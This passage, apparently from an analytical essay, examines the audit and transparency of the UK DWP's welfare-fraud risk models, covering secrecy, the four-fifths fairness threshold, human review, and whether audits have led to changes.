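According to Trendall, DWP argues that this information could help people defraud the department. The argument is plausible for some of it. A fraudster who knew the model's inputs and their weights could invent a claim with a low score, and one who knew which kinds of claim were rare in the training data might guess where the model was weak. The argument is much less convincing for the number of women, disabled people or older claimants in the data. France's Cnaf also has to prevent fraud, yet it published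 its current model's source code.

Secrecy can also protect only a limited amount of money. Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused. If disclosure had made the model useless, the direct loss would have been at most about £1.7 million a year. The true loss could be higher, because the model may also deter fraudsters and DWP's other checks might use some of the same information. But DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings had covered the model's cost.

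Someone who thinks a public body has wrongly refused a freedom of information request can complain to a regulator. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the register has no such complaints route, so departments risk "marking their own homework". An independent reviewer could read the withheld answers in confidence and publish a judgment on whether each one needs to stay secret.

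Parliament has also struggled to get figures. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims DWP's models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP answered that it uses no such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be literally true, since the advances model refers requests for advances to an official for review. But DWP did not mention that model or the figures on age it had already published. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model that chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review.

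### Who decides what counts as a pass

Even with full access, an audit's result depends on the measure and the pass mark. Sweden's benefits agency wrote a test that its own model could easily pass. DWP borrowed the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American hiring, and treats a difference between groups as "notable" only if the ratio falls outside 0.80 to 1.25.

A model can stay within this range on both of DWP's measures and still treat honest claimants from different groups quite differently. Suppose it refers 10 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of those referrals are correct, so it wrongly refers 6 per cent of the group. It refers 12.4 per cent of a second group and 32.4 per cent of those referrals are correct, so it wrongly refers 8.4 per cent. The ratios are 1.24 for referrals and 0.81 for correct referrals. Neither ratio is notable under DWP's rule, but wrong referrals are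 40 per cent more common in the second group.

DWP also interpreted its results inconsistently, describing the success rate for non-UK nationals as equivalent to that for UK nationals in one part of its assessment and counting it as reduced in another. If an outside body set the measures and pass marks before anyone saw the results, a system's owner would have less freedom to choose a convenient interpretation.

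Ragnedda and Ruiu's more basic objection is that most audits accept a system's purpose as given. They point to the health care software that used cost as a measure of illness and describe it as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors, and who can challenge a decision.

These questions would have been useful in France, where Cnaf's model looks for overpayments but not for underpayments. An auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would have no reason to mention this. Auditors have no democratic mandate to decide what a welfare agency should look for, but they can make the agency explain its choice and list the alternatives it rejected. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also give the people affected a say before a system goes into use. The EU requires an assessment of a system's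 effects on fundamental rights, but it only encourages giving them a say "where appropriate".

Zuiderveen Borgesius cites research warning that people who review a computer's recommendation may "rubber stamp" it because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case, and that some follow it to reduce their own responsibility. Yet agencies often answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which DWP calls the "ultimate safeguard". To guard against rubber-stamping, DWP doesn't tell officials which requests the model flagged. In Allegheny County, screeners could see the scores but still disregarded some of the wrong ones.

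Human review can reduce wrongful refusals, but an agency should measure how well it works. It could mix cases with known correct answers into the reviewers' regular work and count the reviewers' mistakes for each group.

### Whether audits have changed systems

Changes have followed several audits, although it is hard to prove that the audits caused them. Systems from the companies named in *Gender Shades* had much lower error rates when researchers retested them. Amsterdam stopped its pilot after the city's own measurements showed that the model was not working. An auditor's legal powers may matter as much as the quality of the analysis. Sweden's agency withdrew its model only during an inspection by the data protection authority, seven years after the agency's supervisory body had found unequal treatment.

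In Britain, pressure from MPs changed what DWP discloses. The Public Law Project gave evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP admitted to the committee that the advances model "did not work very well at first". It promised to test new models on small groups before using them widely and to publish its analyses of bias, but declined to give more detail on how it would prevent unfair effects. The fairness assessment of July 2025 followed, and then the register entry.

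Well-known cases like these are not representative of audits in general. Reporters are more likely to write about an audit that ends a project than about one the owner ignores or never publishes, so the share of all audits that lead to changes may be much lower.

Retraining a model may also leave its main fault in place. DWP promised to retrain the advances model because of its poor results for older claimants and the gap between UK and non-UK nationals. Newer training examples could help if the old ones no longer resembled current requests. But if officials had been too quick to refuse some groups, the new model would learn from the same kind of decisions as the old one.
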